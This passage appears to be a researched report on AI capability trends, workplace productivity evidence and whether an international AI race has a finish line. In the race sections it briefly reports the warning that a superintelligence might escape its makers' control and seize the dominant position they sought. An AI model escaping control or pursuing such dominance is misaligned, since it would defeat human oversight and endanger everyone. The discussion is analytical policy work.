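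METR has since changed its methods. In September it tested Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) on five difficult tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT competition with a limited budget. On 20 November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

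These weaknesses matter for the economy because most jobs don't consist of tasks that a program can score. METR lists several reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are clean and complete, whereas real work often involves other people and unwritten goals. METR also times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, and someone who knew the project might need far less. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If software agents could handle ten-hour tasks, agents in some other occupation might manage only tasks of a few minutes.

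### Success rates on real work

AI companies have begun to publish figures from tasks that their own staff wanted done, which avoids some of these problems. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that in November OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

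Performance is improving very fast but is well below what the benchmark would suggest. The curve through Mythos Preview's two horizons gives an 80 per cent chance of success on a three-hour task and about 69 per cent on a six-hour one. OpenAI's agents did much worse, though they used newer models. Naam makes the same comparison at a fixed success rate. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he projects from the models' general benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long.

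Part of that gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, while the companies presumably have their own experienced staff in mind. Naam cites an estimate that experts may be up to ten times as fast. If they were ten times as fast, a gap of 33 to 41 times would shrink to about three to four times. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools, so the adjusted gap could be too large or too small.

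He also argues that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as OpenAI warns, its staff may hand over different tasks as the models improve. If they give better agents harder work, the success rate can stay flat while the agents get much more done. A benchmark keeps its tasks fixed, so it is better for comparing models over time, though worse for predicting success in a particular workplace.

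Task length is only one reason why agents fail. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79 per cent of cases when monitoring training runs and 72 per cent when answering technical questions. They succeeded in only 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run the company's models, and 29 per cent when building environments to train and test models. A manager would learn more from these separate success rates than from any single time horizon.

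### From code to software that people use

Even a completed task may add little to what a firm produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The officer chose to count merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before someone merges them. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

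He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Early users of AI had already been far more productive than non-users before they started using it, so the study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same over those months. If a developer went from 10 pull requests a month to 14 while the colleagues went from 10 to 12, the method would attribute a rise of about 17 per cent to AI (1.4 / 1.2 ≈ 1.17).

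Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI, and it kept rising with further use. At the company's actual levels of use, output rose to an estimated 1.5 times its earlier level, and it doubled only after roughly nine months of use. Across the company, pull requests per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The pull requests also got larger, which is evidence against the idea that developers met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

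This is one of the largest gains measured in a real workplace. Earlier studies had very mixed results, including one in which experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer with AI. But the company's developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools, so He and colleagues can't determine the exact size of the effect. They also regard the company as close to an ideal case and its results as an upper bound for the industry.

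Much of the extra work fell to reviewers. Each one handled about twice as many pull requests as before, automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers reversed or repaired merged changes about as often as before, so there was no immediate sign of worse code, though it is harder to know whether anyone still understood all of it.

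In their May 2026 working paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the process further, to finished software and its users. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately.

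The paper distinguishes three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that complete a task independently brought it to 180 per cent. The effect gets much smaller at each stage closer to a finished product.

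| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adopting all three generations, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort, such as reviewing and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. This means that if human effort becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to AI's output, a firm will change the ratio of the two by only about a quarter of a per cent.

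An elasticity this low puts a hard limit on the gains. If A is the amount of AI-produced work, H is human effort and both have equal weight, the production function at one stage would be

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With AI work (A) and human effort (H) both at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output to about 1.21. Increasing A a thousandfold raises it only to 1.26, which is about the most that AI work can achieve unless human effort increases too. Different weights would change this ceiling, but there would still be one as long as people remain necessary. If AI takes over the human part of the stage, the ceiling disappears, so better models could change the result abruptly.

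A software release can contain one small repair or a hundred new features, so a 30 per cent rise in releases may understate how much software improved. To check, Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. New applications had become more common since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Yet the total use of new applications in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share never attracted even a modest number of users. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people need more time to find the good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which could account for some of the largest benefits.

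### Firms, profits and jobs

Surveys of whole firms find still smaller effects. Yotzov and co-authors surveyed more than 5,000 executives in 2026, and about nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. An executive may well miss a gain of 1 or 2 per cent, so the survey can't rule out small effects across many firms, but it makes large, widespread effects very unlikely.

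AI adoption is growing, but from a fairly low level. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months in responses to the same Census Bureau question, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026. This measure counts a small shop the same as a bank, and a company that rebuilt its operations around AI agents the same as one where an employee uses a chatbot to write advertisements.

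Large companies have moved faster. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 per cent. This is compatible with nine in ten executives seeing no effect in the other survey, because that survey was about productivity rather than earnings. A firm can cut a cost, and so report an effect on profit, without noticing a change in its overall productivity. Profits can also stay flat while productivity rises, if competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers.

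The clearest sign that AI may be affecting the labour market is in the employment of young people. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. AI could plausibly cause such a gap, because firms often give beginners the well-defined tasks that agents do best, and it is easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. The cause is disputed, however. Software and similar industries, which are among the most exposed to AI, may have cut back on beginners for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or too much hiring a few years earlier. To separate the causes, researchers would have to compare firms that faced the same business conditions but adopted AI at different times.

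### Delay, hidden benefits or narrow ability

One explanation for the weak economic effects is that firms haven't yet reorganised around AI, just as the first factories to use electricity didn't reorganise right away. The software company fits this explanation quite well. Its developers gained little on the day they adopted AI and much more after months of use, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of three successive model releases from one another. If learning accounts for most of the gain, firms that started in 2026 should see much larger effects in 2027 even with the same models.

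In data from Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, the effects follow the timing of major model launches, which suggests that the models' limited ability was holding developers back. Both explanations could easily be true, since people learn to use a tool while the tool itself improves. The software company also saw almost no gain in its old code and the largest gains in its newer projects. The models may lack the ability to work on old code, because it depends on knowledge that nobody wrote down, but the cause could equally be organisational, since the company could document or rewrite the code.

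Economic statistics might also be missing a large benefit to consumers, because GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. This is surely part of the explanation, but the missing benefit would have to be enormous to hide a transformation. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, two percentage points of growth is $600 billion, or about $1,750 per resident. To hide that much growth, unmeasured benefits would have to rise by about that amount every year. Demirer and colleagues considered a version of this explanation for apps, in which people switch to new ones that suit them better without using apps more overall, but the growing number of apps with hardly any users gave it little support.

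The remaining explanation is that AI is very good at a limited range of tasks and the rest of the work holds back the overall gains. This fits OpenAI's uneven success rates, the shrinking effects from code to releases, and the failure of models to design an evaluation that METR's staff would use. If it is right, gains will stay modest until models improve at judgement and review, however well firms reorganise. This explanation is the most pessimistic about present models, but it also allows for the most sudden change, because a model that removed the last bottleneck in a process would release all the gains the bottleneck had held back.

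### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed a way to look for such a change in economic data before it was complete. He defines a singularity as the point at which rapid progress in computing and AI crosses some boundary, after which economic growth increases sharply. His definition does not involve consciousness, general intelligence or machines that design other machines. An early version of the paper (Nordhaus, 2015) appeared long before ChatGPT.

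Nordhaus argues that the economic importance of rapidly cheapening computing depends mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose firms spend 5 per cent of their budgets on information and its price falls by nine tenths. If the elasticity is 2, they replace so many other inputs with information that its share of spending rises to about 34 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy somewhat more information but save most of the money, and the share falls to about 1.6 per cent. In the first case, the fastest-improving part of the economy makes up a growing share of it, and overall growth speeds up. In the second, the economy depends increasingly on the parts that improve slowest.

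Nordhaus derived six tests from this model, by the count of a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*. One is whether productivity growth is accelerating, and when he looked, it was slowing down. Another is whether the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital is rising towards 100 per cent, because if machines can replace workers in nearly everything, almost all income should eventually go to the machines' owners. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which the post takes to mean not before 2100.

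The tests could give some warning. The capital share, for example, should start to climb well before it nears 100 per cent. But the tests assume that past data are a reasonable guide to the elasticity, meaning how easily machines can replace people. Those data came from an economy in which computers mostly followed instructions people had written, and an AI that could do new kinds of work might change the elasticity. The tests would then keep giving reassuring results until shortly before the change.

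Demirer and colleagues provide more recent evidence on Nordhaus's question, although they weren't applying his tests. In software, where AI is strongest, they found an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. Because this is far below 1, the two are strong complements, and cheaper AI makes the scarce human stages more important. The estimate covers one industry up to early 2026 and measures something narrower than Nordhaus had in mind. It still suggests that the economy hadn't crossed his boundary even in software, where one would expect that to happen first.

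### What the evidence implies for the thresholds

AI passes Karnofsky's wage test if it could do, unaided and at about human cost, the work that earned over half of the world's wages in 2016. Low adoption therefore doesn't show that AI fails the test. Nobody has measured AI against a representative sample of the world's work, so the share it could do is unknown. But agents at OpenAI, doing the kind of work they are best at, fail on more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It is very hard to believe that they could do most of the work in sales, teaching, farming and construction with no help.

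Cost is a smaller obstacle for work at a screen. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and agents did about 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. If the two figures describe roughly the same people, an hour of an agent's work cost a little over $50. That is about twice the $25 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed, but when an agent succeeds, it usually does far more in an hour than a person. So AI currently seems to fall short of the wage test mainly because it can't do enough of the work reliably and because so much of the work is physical.

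The growth thresholds concern AI's effects, and they are far from being met. World output hasn't come close to growing by 30 per cent in a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues set a much lower threshold for productivity growth, but AI hasn't had an effect of that size either. With a historical rate of 1 per cent a year, AI would have to add at least two percentage points. If the one in ten executives who reported an effect in the survey by Yotzov and co-authors ran firms of average size, and AI had made each of those firms 20 per cent more productive, productivity across all firms would have risen by 2 per cent in three years, or about two thirds of a percentage point a year.

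Software alone can't make up the difference. If the software industry produced 3 per cent of an economy's output, and its own output grew by 30 per cent over two years with no extra workers or equipment, overall productivity would rise by less than half a point a year. Even doubling software output in two years would add only one and a half points a year. Software could have a larger effect by making other industries more productive, but the firm surveys would then show bigger gains than they do.

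It is still unclear how much of the shortfall is ability that firms haven't used. Cunningham and colleagues write of AI research that "automatability does not imply automation", since a company may keep employing people after a machine could replace them. The best evidence therefore comes from places where little stands in the way of using AI. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and the company that He and colleagues studied paid for as much AI as its developers wanted. What agents still fail to do there is mostly beyond their present ability. Comparing these places with an ordinary firm gives a rough idea of how much ability is unused.

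Developers at the software company were merging about twice as many changes, while most American firms weren't using AI at all. If other firms got even half of that gain in their office work, the effect would be easy to see in national statistics, and it might exceed the productivity threshold for a few years if they did so quickly. Wider use of the AI of late 2026 could therefore make many economies noticeably richer. But even at OpenAI, people still supplied most of the main ideas behind its newest models and had to take over when agents failed. AI would pass the wage test, or keep output growing by 30 per cent a year, only if developers built systems that can do the work those people still do.

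## Whether an AI race has a finish line

No developer has yet built such systems, but governments already plan to win the race for them. The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by describing the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI. The three officials who signed the introduction write that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They call it imperative to win, "just like we won the space race".

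Everyone could see who had won the space race when Americans landed on the Moon in 1969. But the Moon became the finish line only after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and put the first person into orbit. The prize was also smaller than expected. According to Gulf News' *The next space race is artificial intelligence*, Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, had predicted that the winner would gain "control, total control, over the Earth". The United States gained prestige and a good deal of technology, but no control over the Soviet Union. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* calls the result inconclusive.

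It is hard to find a clear event in the Action Plan that would end the AI race. Having the largest ecosystem is a position in a ranking, which can change every year. The plan also quotes President Trump's aim to "achieve and maintain" technological dominance, and maintaining dominance has no end point. The economist Jason Furman concludes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?* that there is no such thing as winning. He compares AI companies to makers of ever faster cars. A 500-mile-an-hour car matters to racing drivers, as the best model may matter for cybersecurity and some research, but most people would be content with a car that does 100.

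AGI doesn't give the AI race a clear finish line, as the Moon landing did for the space race. Huang said in March 2026 that "we've" achieved AGI, and no government conceded the race. If a finish line exists, it has to be a capability that settles the contest whether or not people agree on what to call it.

### A decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a capability a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A reading group debated the idea in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014).

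Bostrom compares how far the second project is behind the first with how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. For six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted, including the atomic bomb and the first satellite, he put the lag between the two countries at one month to five years. If AI made the transition in a few weeks, the leading project would almost certainly finish before any other had started. If the transition took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

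The outcome is less obvious when the transition takes an intermediate time, such as a year. Suppose the leader takes nine months to reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A rival six months behind starts its own transition in month 6 and reaches its crossover in month 15, three months after the leader has superintelligence. Bostrom thought the leader could use that time to disable the rival's project and make its control permanent.

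Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into a policy argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He claimed that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. Later that year, a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that recommendation and a more recent statement by Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

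The importance of AI doesn't by itself mean that the race to develop it has a finish line. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the industrial revolution did, the country that led its development wouldn't necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Paul Christiano had made a similar point in the 2014 reading group. He wrote that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world, but without such a change he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

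### Leaks, copies and conquest

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), US law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no end. Their main evidence is how quickly AI developers learn from one another. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had trained R1. Developers also train models on other models' answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

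Developers can learn a lot from a rival's model even when the rival explains little about how it was made. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but said little about its methods. Competitors then knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. Arbel and Tokson infer that when a leader speeds up, its rivals may speed up too.

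A few countries and firms have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, because both technologies depend on factories, huge investments and skills that nobody has written down. AI knowledge spreads more easily, through papers, products and researchers who change employers.

Most of their examples, though, involve something the leader had published or sold. A developer whose AI was rapidly improving its successors might keep the best ones to itself. Competitors can't distil a model they can't use, so they would have to rely on spies or on hiring the leader's staff. Arbel and Tokson expect espionage, and they consider models in company data centres easier targets than nuclear secrets in government buildings. We can only guess how far secrecy would slow the spread of ideas.

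Arbel and Tokson also think a lasting commercial victory is unlikely. In markets with strong network effects, a product becomes more useful to each customer as others join, so people stay on the largest social network even if they dislike it. But a language model is about as useful to a lawyer whether or not her friends use the same one. Customers can switch when another model becomes cheaper or better, although Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that companies might still find ways to keep them.

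Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country could win in any lasting way only by permanently disabling its rival. It would have to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. They want politicians who mean this by "winning the race" to defend it in public.

The obvious objection is that self-improving AI could give the leader a durable lead. They reply that this would require exponential growth, which they doubt will happen because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and models' performance has risen by roughly equal steps for each multiplication of computing power. They also expect hardware, industry and electricity to become bottlenecks, and China may be better placed than the United States to supply some of them. Competitors would therefore soon catch up once their own systems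 began to improve themselves.

### What the winner does next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern supposes that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China, which is nearly everything the race's supporters want, and asks, "Then what?" Other countries would know that AGI is possible, and they could borrow, steal or imitate much of the method. The winner would have millions of AGIs and about a year to use them.

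Gwern suggests that the United States could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, get the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, or share the technology to placate China. It could also have a year of economic growth above 10 per cent before the Chinese systems arrive. He expects governments to choose an easier stopgap. He rejects "ask the AGIs" as a plan because any workable plan they suggested would be one that the government had already been unwilling to carry out.

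American history after 1945 supports him. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, a much longer lead than most people claim anyone has in AI. Bostrom describes two ways it might have made its monopoly permanent. Some prominent intellectuals, including John von Neumann, wanted it to threaten or launch a first strike. The government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946, and Stalin refused. A member of the 2014 reading group doubted that bombing would have worked anyway, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing vast territory and most of its industry to Germany a few years earlier. Building the atomic bomb was a clear event and brought an enormous military advantage, yet the arms race continued for decades.

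Supporters of an American lead can answer Gwern without proposing conquest. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" because it gives them room to slow down and make AI safe. This is a coherent use for a lead, but slowing down uses the lead up, and the argument doesn't give the race a finish line. A developer four months ahead can pause for at most four months before its rival catches up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

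All of these plans assume that the winner controls what it has built. Rendall and colleagues warn that if a superintelligence escaped control, it might itself take the dominant position its makers wanted. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the same doubt and treats what would count as a decisive advantage as an open research question. It asks, for example, whether such an advantage would have to include the ability to destroy nuclear arsenals, or whether persuasion or economic strength could be enough. Without an answer, a government can't know how close it is to a decisive advantage.

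### From a lag to a gap

Whether a small lead can become decisive depends heavily on the shape of growth, and a short derivation makes this clear. Let A(t) be the leader's capability in month t. It has to be a quantity for which "twice as much" makes sense, such as the amount of research that a developer's AI can do in a day. A benchmark score usually won't do, because its zero point is arbitrary. The follower moves along the same path four months later, so its capability is A(t − 4), and the leader's relative advantage is

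ratio = A(t) / A(t − 4)

With linear growth, capability rises by the same amount every month. If A(t) = t, the ratio of the leader's capability to that of a rival four months behind is t / (t − 4), which shrinks towards 1. The leader stays four units ahead, but those four units matter less as both totals rise.

If A(t) grows exponentially, doubling every four months, it is proportional to 2^(t/4). The leader is always exactly one doubling ahead of the follower, so the ratio between them stays at 2.

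With hyperbolic growth, capability heads for a vertical asymptote, as in the earlier equation with r = 2. If the leader is s months from the asymptote, its capability is proportional to 1/s. The follower is s + 4 months away, so its capability is proportional to 1/(s + 4), and

ratio = (s + 4) / s = 1 + 4/s

The ratio is 1.33 when the leader is 12 months from the asymptote, 2 at four months and 5 at one month. The table shows the three paths on the same calendar, with the asymptote in month 24.

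| Month | Linear growth | Exponential growth, doubling every four months | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.50 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 23 | 1.21 | 2 | 5 |

In month 12, the hyperbolic race looks the closest of the three, although it is the only one in which the leader will pull away. Linear growth also produces a narrow gap, so a narrow gap today is equally poor evidence for and against a finish line ahead.

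The derivation also shows a weakness in Arbel and Tokson's answer to the self-improvement argument. They expect competitors to catch up once their own systems start improving themselves, but a follower on the same exponential path never catches up in relative terms, and on a hyperbolic path it falls further behind. To catch up, it needs either a faster path or a leader that slows down. But exponential growth alone doesn't make a modest lead decisive, because a twofold advantage stays twofold. The case for a finish line therefore usually requires a growth rate that rises over time.

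A very fast exponential would be an exception. If capability doubled every month, a developer four months ahead would have 16 times its rival's capability, even though the curve has no asymptote. If capability doubled every year, the same lead would give it only 1.26 times as much. However, growth would have to accelerate to get from a slow exponential to a fast one.

The follower is four months behind the leader in every column of the table. In four months it will be able to do whatever the leader can do today, so the leader has to turn its advantage into lasting control before then. Gwern's question therefore matters most in the case that favours the leader.

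### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that nobody copies, nobody slows down and nobody interferes. None of these is likely to hold for long.

Suppose the follower cuts its lag from four months to one by copying the leader. With exponential growth, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.19. With hyperbolic growth and the leader one month from the asymptote, it falls from 5 to 2. Copying can offset much of the advantage from acceleration if the follower has the chips to run what it copies. Bostrom thought a follower might lose this help if it fell too far behind, as a cyclist loses the shelter of the riders in front. A follower several generations behind might not understand the leader's methods or have the equipment to use them.

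Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement would widen the leader's gap over a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If the leader slows down first, the gap can close or keep growing, depending on how much the leader slows. Suppose the leader has a fivefold advantage when it runs out of possible improvements, one month short of the asymptote, where its growth curve would become infinite. If the follower continues on the original path, the advantage falls to threefold after two months and disappears after four. If the leader instead settles into doubling every month, and the follower later does the same, the advantage climbs to sixteenfold and stays there for as long as that pace lasts. A shortage of electricity or chips could also stop one developer and let the other overtake it.

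The leader in a race might sabotage the follower to extend its lead, as Bostrom suggested. But a government that expected to lose everything within months would also have a strong motive to sabotage the leader, or even to attack. Rendall and colleagues mention fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile, which would remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Such fears, even if unjustified, could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

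*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models how beliefs about the prize affect this danger. In the model, when both states are sure that superintelligence is possible and don't fear a catastrophe enough, the one behind becomes desperate and the one ahead becomes overconfident. Moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause rational in more cases, because neither side knows whether anyone can win. A smaller prize for the winner also makes a pause more stable. Officials who announce that a finish line is near may therefore make an agreement harder to reach, whether or not they are right.

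Even a large research advantage might not give the leader power over a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that very advanced AI might well be decisive against a country with today's AI but not against one only slightly behind. They discuss the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which require factories. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, likewise asks how a marginal lead in models becomes military domination when energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also matter. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. A fivefold advantage in research would have to produce enough working weapons before the follower had the same designs.

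### The burden of proof

Anyone who claims that a developer is close to the finish line is therefore also making a claim about acceleration. If chips and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, effective computing power grows about ninefold a year. At that pace, a four-month lag puts a developer behind by a factor of about 2.1, close to the exponential case in the table. For the same lag to put it behind by a factor of 5, effective computing power would have to grow about 125-fold a year.

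More spending on chips could supply part of the increase, but factories and power stations take years to build, and rivals can build them too. The rest would have to come from self-sustaining acceleration, but in a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues put today's systems below the threshold for it.

Anyone who says the race is nearly decided needs the same evidence as someone who says a runaway has begun. They also need reasons to think the lead would survive copying and interference, and an account of what the leader would do with that lead before the follower caught up.

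## Ways of defining a win that can be applied now

A government can try to stay ahead in AI without believing in a finish line, just as a company can try to keep the largest share of its market. But the government has to say what it wants to be ahead in. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The remark would be true of any contest, and nobody could use it to check whether a policy was working.

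A usable definition of winning needs four things:

- the contestants;
- a quantity that someone can measure;
- a date or period for measuring it;
- the benefit that people expect from the lead, so that they can later check whether it came.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. OpenAI could fall far behind Anthropic without the United States losing anything to China. A lead by American companies helps the US government only if its agencies can use the companies' models.

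David Sacks, as the White House's adviser on AI, proposed a more definite test: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The "stack" is everything from chips and data centres to models and technical standards. Sacks specifies the contestants and a number but no date, and it is unclear what the 80 per cent refers to. If it means people, the target is almost out of reach. About 17 per cent of the world's people live in China, and if they all used Chinese products, about 96 per cent of everyone else would have to use the American stack. If it means computing power for AI, American companies are already close.

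### Five races at once

Colin Kahl, a former US defence official, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND argued in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* (2025) that the United States needs more than innovation to compete with China. Their own summary of the article, Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, divides the competition into five races:

- to innovate, which is the race for AGI;
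- to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies;
- to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption;
- to build the technology that the rest of the world uses;
- to the bottom, in which competitors cut corners on safety.

Kahl and Mitre judged that the United States had a narrow lead in innovation but thought its position in the other four was far more precarious. American companies were strong in software, for example, but had fallen behind in manufacturing. A country can therefore have the best model and still be losing overall.

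The list is a good guide to what a single score would hide, but it doesn't yet define a win. Kahl and Mitre set no date for any of the five items and support several judgments with descriptions instead of measurements. Much has also changed since 2025.

### The best model

People usually measure a lead in models by how many months the other side takes to match what the leader could already do. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

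Neither figure measures the general gap between the United States and China. "Open" describes how a company releases a model, not where the company is based. Meta has released open models, and a Chinese company can keep its best one closed. The institute tested only two Chinese models, and only in one field. A model could be six months behind at breaking into computers but just as good at translation.

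Epoch AI's figure still implies that China lags by at most four months on that measure, if the best open model is Chinese and the best closed one is American. This is because China's best model of any kind is at least as good as its best open one.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the overall gap at roughly two to three months, down from 12 to 14, even though the United States was tightening controls on chip exports during that period. This fits within Epoch AI's limit, but estimates of such short lags depend heavily on when they are made. If Chinese companies release a new model every four months, and each one matches the best American model of two months earlier, the lag is two months on release day and grows to six just before the next release, although neither country has changed pace. An estimate of two to three months and one of four to seven could therefore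 describe the same competition.

Public models also give an incomplete picture, since companies don't release all their systems. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts came from a model it hadn't released. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the gap between public models.

The United States is ahead by this definition. Companies can influence the result more easily than under the other definitions, by preparing a model for a well-known benchmark or by timing a release. The definition also doesn't establish how much a lead of a few months matters. Arbel and Tokson point out that customers also care about cost, speed and reliability, so they don't all choose the most capable system.

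### Chips, customers and electricity

The Action Plan's own aim, the largest AI "ecosystem", seems easier to measure, since chips and customers can be counted. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026) argues that neither country can achieve true dominance, but it puts American companies' share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70 per cent and the Chinese share at around 10 per cent.

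If computing power tripled every year in both countries, that sevenfold advantage would put China about 21 months behind the United States. Chinese models lag by far less, so Chinese companies must be getting more from each chip, copying from the leaders, or using chips they don't control.

Some Chinese companies trained models on rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres, using advanced American chips that they couldn't buy, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The US Commerce Department issued rules against such remote access on 16 November. A rented chip adds to the owner's share if we count who controls chips, and to the renter's if we count who uses them. Most published comparisons would look different if they switched from one measure to the other.

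China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, against about 4,400 in the United States, according to the energy research group Ember. But homes and factories use most of that, and a data centre needs spare power in the right place, so the figures are a better guide to how fast China could expand than to how much AI it can run today. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, thinks China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. He thinks the United States should build more power stations and revive its manufacturing, and he prefers "win the AI future" to "win the AI race".

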